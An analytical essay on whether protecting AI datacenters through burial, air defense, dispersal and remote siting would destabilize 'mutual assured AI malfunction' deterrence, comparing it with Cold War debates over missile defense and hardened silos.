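# Hardening, Dispersal and Remote Siting of AI Datacenters: Do They Threaten Mutual Vulnerability?

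## Why would anyone want datacenters to stay open to attack?

An AI datacenter is a group of buildings full of specialized chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The largest can draw as much electricity as a big city and cost tens of billions of dollars to build. Since 2025 some writers on strategy have argued that peace between rival AI powers depends on each side being able to disable the other's largest sites. They want to preserve mutual vulnerability, in which neither side can prevent the other from damaging it, and see heavy protection of datacenters as a threat to that condition. Others answer that such valuable equipment needs more protection than it has, and that leaving it exposed tempts attackers. Both camps draw on Cold War arguments over whether defenses against nuclear missiles would make nuclear war more or less likely.

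### What a frontier datacenter is

A frontier datacenter is a site with enough AI chips to train or run the most capable AI models of its time. The computing power available for this is called compute. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry through satellite images and building permits, counts buildings as one datacenter if they run AI hardware, share an owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, so a single site can be large. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, covers about 3.5 square kilometers and will cost about $32 billion to build and equip.

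Training drives much of this growth. A chatbot model is a long list of numbers, called weights. In a training run, chips pass huge quantities of text and other data through the model, measure the error in its guesses, adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeat this for weeks or months. Training xAI's Grok 4 took around 500 trillion trillion operations, which Epoch AI calculates would take a 2024 iPad Pro about 400,000 years. The compute used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year. When a run ends, engineers can copy the weights to other machines, so an attacker who wants to keep a model from existing must act before training finishes. After that, an attack on the site takes away only the machines that run the model.

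The chips in a training run split the arithmetic and must keep exchanging results, so engineers pack them close together. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack in an ordinary datacenter uses. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so builders run liquid coolant across the chips and expel the heat outdoors through large chillers or cooling towers.

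Epoch AI points out that this cooling equipment reveals the sites because it has to stand in the open air and is clearly visible from orbit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes other features that analysts can identify in commercial images, such as electrical substations and long rows of backup generators. A rival can find the building this way, but the images do not show the chips inside or whether they are serving a chatbot or training a new model.

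Companies could split one training run among distant sites to use spare electricity wherever the grid has it. In late 2025, Epoch AI guessed that most would keep training at one site for another two years, because single sites were growing fast enough and links between sites add points of failure, though it called this outcome far from clear. Sites have kept growing since. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware as of November. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI expects about a fifth of them to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

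Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the 86 sites Epoch tracks hold 44 percent of the world's compute. That is concentrated enough for an attacker to draw up a list of targets, but 86 sites are far too many for one strike to end a country's AI industry, and a single datacenter may run many unrelated jobs at once.

### Punishment, denial and the timing of an attack

Deterrence means discouraging people from an act by changing what they expect to follow from it. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return. A government might warn, for instance, that it will answer a crippling cyberattack on its power grid with missiles. This can work even if the government has no defenses, as long as its enemies believe the threat. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as when engineers secure the grid so well that an attacker expects to fail. It requires no threat, but the defenses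 have to hold.

The best-known example of deterrence by punishment is mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which either of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after being struck first. Because cities on both sides remain exposed, neither government can gain by attacking. This reasoning led the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

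Strategists also separate two motives for striking first. A government attacks preemptively when the other side is about to strike, for example by bombing an airfield where loaded bombers are warming their engines. An attack is preventive if the government strikes because the other side is growing stronger and waiting will make matters worse, as when it bombs a reactor that might yield a weapon in five years. Lawyers have generally found preventive attacks much harder to excuse.

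### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, released the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. They applied deterrence to the race for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics.

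The argument is that a country that alone had superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, perhaps including weapons that cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would take no comfort in American assurances that the United States would use such a system only for peaceful ends. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and would try to stop it. At present they could, because the hardware is expensive and exposed, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of chips for months or years. Leaders who foresee this have reason not to seek dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

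The sabotage they have in mind, in the passages reported by the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, starts with insiders who tamper with training data and hackers who quietly spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants come next. Missile strikes on datacenters would follow only if these failed, and the three think such strikes "likely unnecessary." They want governments to settle this order of hostile acts, known as an escalation ladder, in advance.

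Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear program. By the definitions above, that is mostly prevention, and the original paper did use the phrase "preventive sabotage." The difference matters for protection because a preventive attacker worries about losing the chance to attack, and a bunker under construction is one of the things that can take that chance away.

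MAIM also differs from MAD in its target. Under MAD, a government that attacks loses its cities, whereas under MAIM, a government that bids for dominance loses the project it used to make the bid. This is closer to denial than to punishment. Because the threat is to disable the datacenter or the work inside it, each layer of protection directly weakens the deterrent. Armor on a datacenter would hardly weaken a threat against something else of value.

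MAIM also faces an objection from Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, and his colleagues. They argue that a state loses its superintelligence project whether it gives the project up or presses on and suffers sabotage, so it has little reason to give up in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not have to stop a determined rival to be useful. Threats can steer the rival away from the riskiest methods, above all from handing AI research over to AI systems entirely, and a rival that insists on protecting itself must spend money and time that would otherwise go into research. This is a weaker claim than the name's echo of MAD suggests, because it describes friction and bargaining more than a standoff that neither side dares to disturb.

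### What the proposal asks of datacenter builders

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no one can currently defend an above-ground datacenter from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight. They say building underground is possible but slow and costly. Hendrycks and Khoja add that frontier sites are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily. The delay would be a disadvantage in itself. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a site planned to match the record but finished ten months late would open with half the capacity of the new record holder.

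Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree not to fortify their datacenters. They warn that even rumors of fortification could raise fears that a rival is preparing a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly say that if a rival refuses transparency and talks and then hardens its program, this confirms its "belligerent intentions." Asking for restraint would be unnecessary if physics and cost were enough to keep datacenters vulnerable. The theory therefore combines a factual claim, that datacenters are vulnerable today, with a policy for keeping them that way. A reader who commented on Hendrycks's post about the paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, complained that the paper kept presenting desired outcomes as inevitable, and this complaint has some force on fortification.

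They ask for only partial restraint. The same post advises developers to "emphasize terrorist-proof security over superpower-proof security," which leaves room for guards, staff vetting and protection of the weights from criminals. The paper also recommends building large datacenters in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer bystanders. Many builders could easily follow that advice. Epoch AI notes that access to power decides where the biggest sites go and that distance from users hardly matters, since a signal travels from Texas to New York in about 12.5 milliseconds while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. Even so, some owners have built near cities, as xAI did with its Colossus site in Memphis.

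Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore oppose one protective measure and recommend another, though both affect a datacenter's exposure to attack. Their aim is broadly consistent, since they want to keep datacenters vulnerable while locating them away from people. But a rival could strike a remote site with fewer deaths and less fear of severe retaliation. It is hard to say whether that makes the deterrent more credible or an attack more likely, and their recommendation does not settle the question.

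### The case for protection

People who want to protect datacenters can argue that an owner with $32 billion in one place has ordinary reasons to guard it against thieves, terrorists and wars that have nothing to do with superintelligence. Leaving it exposed on purpose means accepting those risks for a deterrent whose premises are disputed. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics to whom Hendrycks and Khoja reply, doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. If they are right, leaving datacenters exposed achieves little. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that fully automated AI research could stretch a lead of months into one that nobody can close, and that governments cannot stake their security on that not happening. Much of the case for vulnerability depends on this forecast about automated research.

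Poor intelligence is another reason to protect datacenters. Rehman and his colleagues fear that a government might attack too early because it has misread a rival's progress, which is easy to do when satellites show roofs and chillers but not the work inside. Even a government that makes this mistake has less to gain from attacking a well-protected site. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that misreadings would threaten peace in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it leaves open whether protecting a government's datacenters would make them safer.

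The two sides are not equally vulnerable, either. The United States and China are far ahead of all other countries in AI development, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's datacenter at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the United States agreed to leave its largest sites open to attack, it would put far more compute at risk at each one than China would. But Hendrycks and Khoja see danger in protecting such sites, because a country with a weak AI program might prefer outright war if it lost all hope of sabotaging the leader's program or stealing its models.

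Commenters on Hendrycks's post doubted that datacenters would stay exposed. One argued that any state determined to reach superintelligence first would bury its cluster and cut it off from outside networks. Another observed that a government can be certain of nuclear retaliation but not of successful sabotage, because the target may have improved its cyber security or learned to manage with fewer datacenters. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until governments can move to arrangements they can verify.

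### Four measures and one question

Four measures could change how exposed datacenters are. Burial puts the chips under enough rock or concrete to stop weapons that would wreck a surface building. Air defense shoots down incoming missiles and drones. Dispersal splits compute among many sites, so that losing one does not stop the work. Remote siting places datacenters far from population centers, so fewer people are near them, but it does not protect the machines.

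Each measure could prevent a rival from disabling a frontier datacenter, or only make the attempt slower, more expensive or less deadly. The question is how much protection each one provides, and whether it would be destabilizing in the way critics said missile defense would be, by giving one side a reason to strike before the protection is complete or pushing both sides to build more weapons and datacenters than they otherwise would.

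## Why was missile defense called dangerous when hardened silos were called safe?

Cold War nuclear theorists judged whether a protective measure was stabilizing by what it protected. Many of them wanted more hardening, which means making a site harder to damage. People who warned against shielding cities also urged their governments to put missiles underground, hide them at sea and keep bombers ready to escape, and some hoped the Soviet Union would do the same. Popular accounts often describe these theorists as favoring weapons and opposing protection, which would suggest that they objected to hardening too. Time's *Upsetting a Delicate Balance*, an article on missile defense, summarized the assumption behind decades of peace as "offense is good and defense bad."

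### Weapons before people

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) disputed the assumption of many Western writers in the late 1950s that two countries with hydrogen bombs would deter each other automatically. Bombs deter nobody, he wrote, unless enough of them would survive a surprise attack and still reach their targets, which strategists call a second-strike capability. One journalist had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb's crater, a bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving.

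Wohlstetter wanted the United States to protect its bombers and missiles with a mixture of measures, because each had weaknesses alone. One such measure was spreading bombers among more bases. A squadron might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and the Soviet missile that could destroy it perhaps $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker would spend about a tenth of what the defender lost. Wohlstetter thought some dispersal was essential, but he did not think adding bases would be enough by itself.

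He compared two powers with exposed weapons to gunfighters in a Western, each of whom can reasonably hope to survive only by shooting first. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) used the same image in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. If both men were sure of living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first. Each would also have less reason to fear the other was about to draw, so a false alarm would be less likely to start a fight.

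Schelling argued that measures against surprise attack should protect weapons before people. A city like Chicago can't be hidden, buried or kept in the air, and an air defense with an even chance of saving it from one large bomb would not be worthwhile. The same defense around bombers and missiles might save enough of them to make an attack suicidal. Schelling compared protecting weapons while leaving cities exposed to the old practice of exchanging hostages, except that each side's population stays at home, within reach of the other's weapons. He thought Americans should welcome Soviet missile submarines that they could not find, because a Soviet leader who did not fear losing his weapons to a surprise attack would have one less reason to launch one himself.

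### Two kinds of stability

Later writers distinguished crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first, from arms-race stability, in which neither side gains by building more. Simple arithmetic shows how protection affects both.

A government considering a first strike has to estimate how many warheads would hit it in retaliation. It can multiply the number its rival owns by the share that would survive the attack and the share of survivors that would get through its own defenses. If the rival owns 1,000 warheads, half survive and all of those get through, the attacker should expect 500 to land. Stronger silos might raise the rival's surviving share to 80 percent, which would raise the total to 800. Accurate weapons aimed at those silos, which strategists call counterforce weapons, lower the surviving share. Defenses around the attacker's cities lower the share that gets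 through.

City defenses also work better for whoever strikes first. Suppose a country can intercept 200 warheads. If its enemy launches 1,000, 800 still arrive. But if the country strikes first and destroys 800 of them on the ground, its interceptors might stop the remaining 200. When both countries have such a defense, each can see that the other would benefit from striking first, which makes a crisis more dangerous even if neither wants a war.

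Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, estimated in closed discussions that if the United States built a $10 billion missile defense and the Soviet Union did nothing to counter it, an American first strike would kill 70 million Soviet citizens and Soviet retaliation would kill only 15 million Americans. He argued that Soviet leaders could not accept this and would add weapons until they could again kill about 80 million Americans. The United States would then have to enlarge both its defenses and its offensive forces. He expected this process to continue for two decades.

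Exposed weapons could be provocative too. Wohlstetter had doubts about Thor and Jupiter, two American missiles bound for bases in allied countries, because the Soviet Union could easily destroy them there. They might still have been useful for a surprise attack on Soviet forces. Missiles that could strike first but not retaliate would suggest to Moscow that the United States meant to strike first. Schelling therefore thought arms negotiators might one day ask each other to give up weapons that were too exposed, or even to cover them.

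In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis turned this reasoning into a general account of offense and defense. A fort is usually defensive because it cannot invade anyone. Under nuclear deterrence, he argued, a country that protects its own population can threaten others more freely, so interceptors around cities are mainly offensive. He also classed very accurate warheads as mainly offensive, and hardened missile sites and warning systems as purely defensive. He added that even ordinary forts can serve aggression by making it safer for a country to act elsewhere. In 1936, according to Churchill, Germany's foreign minister predicted that central European countries would change their policies once Germany had fortified its western border, because France could no longer enter Germany.

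### The arithmetic of a silo

A missile silo is an underground concrete shaft with a heavy lid, and a nuclear warhead must land close to it to destroy it. The textbook formula for the chance that one warhead succeeds is

P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

LR is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. CEP is the circular error probable, the median miss distance. The formula assumes that misses scatter evenly around the target in a bell-curve pattern. A warhead then has a one-half chance of landing more than one CEP from the target. Its chance of landing more than two CEPs away is one half to the fourth power, or about 6 percent.

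With a lethal radius of 300 meters and a CEP of 200 meters, the ratio is 1.5 and its square is 2.25. Raising 0.5 to that power gives 0.21, so the warhead has a 79 percent chance of destroying the silo. Suppose engineers strengthen the silo until a warhead has to land within 200 meters. The chance falls to 50 percent. If the attacker then improves its guidance until the CEP is 100 meters, the chance rises to 94 percent, which leaves the defender worse off than at the start. For a force of 1,000 silos, the results look like this:

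| Lethal radius | Median miss | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos left after one warhead each | Silos left after two each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 200 m | 0.79 | 210 | 44 |
| 200 m | 200 m | 0.50 | 500 | 250 |
| 200 m | 100 m | 0.94 | 63 | 4 |

The table assumes that every warhead works and that one explosion does not disturb the next, so it overstates the attacker's chances. Accuracy still matters more than explosive power. The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive yield, so halving the median miss helps an attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. This is why people who welcomed silos worried about better guidance and about missiles that carry several warheads. An attacker that aims two warheads at each silo needs two single-warhead missiles to destroy one silo, whereas one missile with ten warheads can attack five.

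The number of silos also matters. Schelling imagined a government that needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, facing enemy missiles that each have an even chance of destroying one. To leave fewer than 100, the enemy must fire just over 200 missiles if the government owns 200, more than 800 if it owns 400, and more than 2,400 if it owns 800. An agreement that allowed each side many missiles could therefore be safer than one that allowed a few, because a cheater would have to build and hide far more to gain an advantage. Schelling did not think this simplified example was much of an argument for an arms race, but it showed that fewer weapons would not automatically mean less danger.

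### Hiding 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters

By the late 1970s American planners feared that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy most U.S. silos. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to hide missiles instead of relying on concrete. The Air Force would move 200 of the new MX missiles, each with ten warheads, among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have 23 shelters, and because Soviet planners would not know which one it was in, they would have to aim at all 23 to be sure of hitting it, using at least 23 warheads to destroy ten. Attacking all the shelters with one warhead each would take 4,600 warheads, compared with 200 if the same missiles were in ordinary silos.

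The advantage would last only if the Soviet Union could not add warheads, so the plan relied on an arms agreement to cap them. Schelling had pointed out that inspectors who know where missiles are make them easier to attack, so the designers planned to open the shelters in a group from time to time, let Soviet satellites confirm that the group held only one missile, and then close the shelters and move the missile again. Many residents of the two states objected to the amount of land and water the project would take. President Reagan dropped the shelters in 1981.

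The MX was hard to classify as either safe or dangerous. Hiding it gave the Soviet Union less reason to attack it in a crisis, but its ten accurate warheads threatened Soviet silos. A Soviet planner could reasonably have seen it as a first-strike weapon that was also hard to destroy. Protecting a weapon is less reassuring to a rival when that weapon can destroy the rival's own forces.

### A thin shield against China

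The argument over city defenses became public in 1967. That June, President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met at Glassboro, New Jersey, where McNamara explained over lunch why missile defenses were destabilizing. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. The Washington reporter Bernard Gwertzman wrote in *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* (1967) that Kosygin saw nothing provocative in the defenses his country was building. Moscow had been at risk of invasion in 1941, so a Soviet leader could easily think of interceptors as purely defensive.

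McNamara repeated his case in San Francisco on September 18. In that speech, *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967), he described American policy as assured destruction, the American half of MAD. The forces that provided it included 1,000 Minuteman missiles, "carefully protected below ground." Of the more than 2,200 warheads on alert, 400 could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He also warned that a heavy missile defense would lead the Soviet Union to build enough new weapons to cancel it out (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). Gwertzman put the cost of that defense at about $40 billion.

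He then announced a smaller, $5 billion system to defend against China, soon named Sentinel. Pentagon sources told Gwertzman that China would have at most 50 simple long-range missiles by the mid-1970s, which could kill between 5 and 10 million Americans. Sentinel might reduce that to fewer than a million. Spartan missiles would intercept warheads a few hundred miles away, chiefly to protect populated areas. Shorter-range Sprint missiles, which would mainly guard missile sites, would intercept any remaining warheads less than 25 miles from their targets. Neither missile had yet been tried against an incoming warhead. The reasoning was that a thin defense could handle a small arsenal while leaving the Soviet deterrent intact.

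Soviet planners had reasons to doubt this explanation. In August, the president's adviser Walt Rostow (1967) had noted in a *Memorandum* to President Johnson that the system would also give Minuteman significant protection against a Soviet attack. By McNamara's reasoning that part was harmless, since it protected weapons meant for retaliation. The city defenses were the problem, because the radars and factories for a thin system would give the United States a head start on a thick one. McNamara admitted that there would be pressure to expand Sentinel against the Soviet Union, and the next day the newspaper editorial *The Wrong Race* used his own warning against him. Senator William Fulbright predicted that the thin system would soon become thick. Time's *The Missing Card* reported that some critics attacked the plan for doing too little and others for doing too much. Domestic politics also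 favored expansion. A State Department history notes that a thin system would cover only 15 to 25 cities, and that people elsewhere would demand the same protection.

McNamara's earlier *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson had listed five reasons to build missile defenses: to protect cities from China, protect land-based missiles from the Soviet Union, stop missiles launched by accident, discourage blackmail with one or a few missiles, and protect cities from a heavy Soviet attack. Only the last would directly take away the Soviet ability to retaliate. But the same equipment could serve several purposes, and Moscow had to plan for what the equipment might do.

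In 1969 President Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and shifted its main task from protecting cities to protecting Minuteman fields. Much of the hardware stayed the same. The change addressed the main objection of people who opposed city defenses, although many of them doubted that the system would work. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited both countries to a few sites.

### Shelters for civilians

Keith Payne (2021), a critic of the same reasoning, points out that it classes civilian shelters as destabilizing along with interceptors, because both reduce the harm a rival can do in return. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in a city of 900,000 that had no shelters. Blast shelters would raise the number of weapons needed to about 60, and shelters in deep rock could raise it to more than a thousand.

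In the second half of the 1970s some American analysts argued that Soviet civil defense was becoming dangerous. They pointed to evacuation plans and shelters as signs that Soviet leaders might expect to survive a nuclear war and therefore take greater risks. In *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978), the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that an attack with only a few hours' notice would cause well over 100 million Soviet casualties. With a week or more to evacuate the cities and protect the evacuees, casualties might fall to the low tens of millions. The agency did not think the program would embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack.

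Those estimates did not settle the dispute. Wohlstetter had noted that the Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered very well, so a determined government might think it could survive such losses. But the lower figure depended on emptying Soviet cities for days in full view of American satellites. The United States would have had time to put its bombers and submarines on alert, and might have taken the evacuation as a sign that an attack was coming. A plan to evacuate in a crisis may therefore be more destabilizing than permanent shelters, which do not change when tension rises. Schelling did not condemn civil defense. He thought its merits depended on other dangers, including limited wars and trouble made by third countries.

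### The case for defending people

Wohlstetter wanted some protection for cities as well. He did not think it could replace deterrence, because he saw no reliable way to prevent enormous damage from a well-planned surprise attack. But a war might begin by accident, with a smaller and less organized attack, and defenses might then allow 120 million Americans to survive instead of 50 million. He thought it quite wrong to dismiss that difference.

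Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, argued in *The Case for Missile Defense* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1969) that the United States should care more about keeping Americans alive than about being able to kill Russians. He doubted that the Soviet Union would have to answer every improvement in American defenses with more missiles, and thought both governments could limit their offensive forces and spend more on defense. Brennan usually gets credit for the acronym MAD, which he meant as mockery.

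An essay in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023) argues for a similar arrangement, in which agreements limit offensive weapons and each side defends itself as it likes. The essay calls it strange that active and passive defenses should always count as bad for arms control. In answer to the comparison with hostages, it says that ancient kings did exchange family members, but that the practice looked bad even then. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* argued in the 1980s that offensive deterrence might itself be unstable in a severe crisis, and that nothing would protect people if it failed.

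These proposals would help if offensive arsenals became very small. Wohlstetter had warned that a cheater could then gain an overwhelming advantage by hiding even a few weapons. Defenses would reduce that advantage. But such a world is hard to reach while both countries still have thousands of warheads and each suspects the other's defenses.

In 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, said that the United States should deploy the missile defenses being researched under Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative only if they were survivable and "cost-effective at the margin." A defense is survivable if an enemy cannot easily destroy it. If the enemy can, the defense becomes another target worth attacking first. A defense is cost-effective at the margin if adding more of it costs less than adding the offense to overcome it. Suppose it takes two interceptors at $10 million each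 to stop an extra warhead that costs $8 million. The attacker can offset each addition to the defense for less than half the price, so it has every reason to keep building. If the prices were reversed, the attacker would spend more on each new warhead than the defender spent to stop it, and might do better to invest in its own defenses.

McNamara had in effect applied the same test in 1967. He said an enemy could defeat any feasible system by sending more warheads or dummies than there were interceptors. Under Nitze's version, the answer can change with technology, so it is fairer to both sides than a general rule against defense. But each government has to judge the other's costs as well as its own, and officials who want a particular system can easily be optimistic about both.

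In 1984 another political scientist, Charles Glaser, questioned whether even excellent defenses would make the superpowers safer. If both had nearly perfect shields, a small improvement in one side's ability to penetrate the other's could be decisive. A country that relies on thousands of protected warheads can tolerate such an improvement because it would still have far more than it needs. Countries that relied on shields would have to keep racing to preserve them. Glaser also feared that these countries would be more willing to fight large conventional wars.

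### How well has the argument held up?

McNamara's account of the arms race was partly right. The United States put several warheads on each missile partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. But both countries kept adding warheads after the ABM Treaty limited those defenses, so the arms race evidently had other causes too. Multiple warheads also made silos easier to attack, so a reaction to missile defenses in the 1960s helped create the vulnerability that the MX shelters were supposed to fix.

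Historians have also questioned whether American leaders accepted mutual vulnerability. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, finds that Schelling recommended both stability and coercion, though the two often conflict. During the 1961 Berlin crisis, Schelling advised President Kennedy in a memo that if the United States used nuclear weapons, its purpose should be to frighten Soviet leaders and bargain with them, and that destroying targets was incidental. Nitze later objected that three bombs would bring six in reply and then twelve, until someone decided on a full first strike. Gavin also argues that these theorists relied on a simplistic history of surprise attacks and arms races, and that it is unclear how hard stability is to achieve or whether it is always desirable.

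Brendan Green's book *The Revolution That Failed* raises related doubts. In the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* on it, Jasen Castillo cites Nitze as a senior policymaker who did not believe in MAD. Scott Sagan suggests that some weapons built to fight a nuclear war may have indirectly and unintentionally made the arsenals safer to operate. If so, counterforce weapons were not destabilizing in every respect.

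These criticisms weaken the account of policy more than the account of vulnerability. *Variable MADness*, from the newsletter strategicsimplicity, explains that Jervis and Glaser regarded MAD as a fact that persists whether or not governments approve of it. Countries had to invest in protected weapons to reach it, but once both could retaliate after any first strike, each could preserve that ability fairly easily. On this view a modest city defense is mostly a waste of money, because the other side can overcome it. It is hard to see how such a defense could also be very dangerous, except through the reaction to it, which was largely what McNamara warned about.

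Disagreement continues over China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) complains that Americans are reusing the old case against defending their own society, which it says presumes that every rational leader will be extremely cautious. This is a reasonable objection to relying on vulnerability alone, but it does not show that a given defense would pass Nitze's test.

More recent theory has also qualified the older belief that easier defense makes everyone better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small arsenal then keeps the peace. As the advantage moves toward offense, they do worse at first, but better again when offense becomes very strong. The model is far simpler than any real rivalry,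 but it suggests that two countries moving from easy attack toward strong defense could become less secure before they became safer, and that a partly built defense may carry more risk than either no defense or a complete one.

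## Is a datacenter like a city, a missile or a bomb factory?

Cold War theorists could judge a protective measure by what it protected, because missile silos and cities were easy to tell apart. A datacenter is harder to classify. Its owner may value it mainly for the income and services it provides, need it for national defense, or be using it to develop something that would let one country dominate the rest. Protecting it has a different effect in each case.

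### Three roles for one building

If a country's economy comes to depend on AI models that run in a few dozen large datacenters, a rival could hold those sites hostage, as Cold War planners held cities hostage. The country would hesitate to start a war, or a race for superintelligence, if it expected to lose the sites. Shielding them would remove that restraint, as defending cities against missiles would.

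Datacenters make rather poor hostages, though, because their owners could rebuild them, whereas a government cannot replace the people of a city. The threat of losing a datacenter might deter a government from a minor provocation, but hardly from something it considers vital. Some countries also have much less to lose than others. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, because it cannot compete in AI any other way. Threatening Russia's own AI datacenters would do little to stop it.

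A datacenter is more like a missile if a country would need it to fight back. For example, armed forces might rely on AI systems to repair their networks during a cyberattack. If a surprise attack could disable those systems, both governments would have a reason to strike early, as they did when bombers stood on open airfields. Hardening datacenters on both sides would then make everyone safer.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, has built a strategy on this comparison. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also hide, disperse, defend and harden its own, so that nobody could profit from breaking the promise. He wants to reproduce what he considers the true source of nuclear peace: an attacker could always expect retaliation. Frelinger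 and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, draw on the same history in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want to make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They do not present this as a way to win or slow the AI race.

But nuclear retaliation does not depend on frontier datacenters, so a country with missile submarines could still retaliate after losing all its AI chips. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country could probably harden its nuclear systems enough to keep a second-strike capability without leading in AI. Datacenters are therefore like missiles only to the extent that armed forces come to need AI for something that submarines and bombers cannot do.

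A bomb factory cannot fire on anyone, so the attack its owner has to fear is a preventive one. Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran puts datacenters in this category. Protecting a factory looks threatening because it suggests the owner means to finish the weapon whatever anyone else does.

Whether a datacenter could be such a factory depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to emerge unevenly, through many small steps. Some fields, such as biology, are too complex for great intelligence to produce quick results, and even a sound discovery can take years to test and manufacture. If he is right, no single site will produce a decisive weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly once AI systems do the research alone. Neither forecast has much direct evidence, because nobody has yet run AI research without people.

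One site can also play all of these roles in the same week. Engineers can move chips from answering customers to training a new model, and satellite images will not show the change. An attacker who thinks it is bombing a factory may hit something that the victim considers part of its economy or its defenses. Delaney similarly warns that an attack on AI infrastructure may seem more escalatory than the attacker intended.

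War would make these roles even harder to tell apart. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Delaney notes that attacks on American datacenters would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. An enemy might then bomb a datacenter for its contribution to the war, without considering superintelligence.

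### How fear alone can start a fight

Imagine two countries, each with a large AI program that the other could disable. Each must decide whether to hold back or strike without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how one country values each outcome, with higher numbers better, and the other country's payoffs are the same.

| | The other side holds | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
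| Hold | 3 | −3 |
| Strike | 2 | 0 |

Both countries like peace best, but holding is the better choice for each only if it trusts the other to hold too. Game theorists call this pattern a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare.

Let p be the chance that the other side strikes. On average, holding is then worth 3(1 − p) − 3p = 3 − 6p, and striking is worth 2(1 − p) + 0p = 2 − 2p. Holding is better when 3 − 6p > 2 − 2p, that is, when p is below one in four.

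If a government puts the chance of attack at 20 percent, holding is worth 1.8 and striking 1.6, so it holds. If a false alarm raises its estimate to 30 percent, holding is worth 1.2 and striking 1.4, so striking becomes the better choice. The other government can make the same calculation, and if it suspects that its rival has become nervous, its own estimate will rise too. Two countries that both prefer peace can end up fighting because each fears that the other will strike out of fear.

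Now suppose both countries protect their programs, so that a strike does less damage. In the table below, only the payoff to a country that holds and is hit changes.

| Payoff to the side struck | Holding is best while the chance of attack is below |
|---|---|
| −3 | 25 percent |
| −2 | 33 percent |
| −1 | 50 percent |
| 0 | 100 percent |

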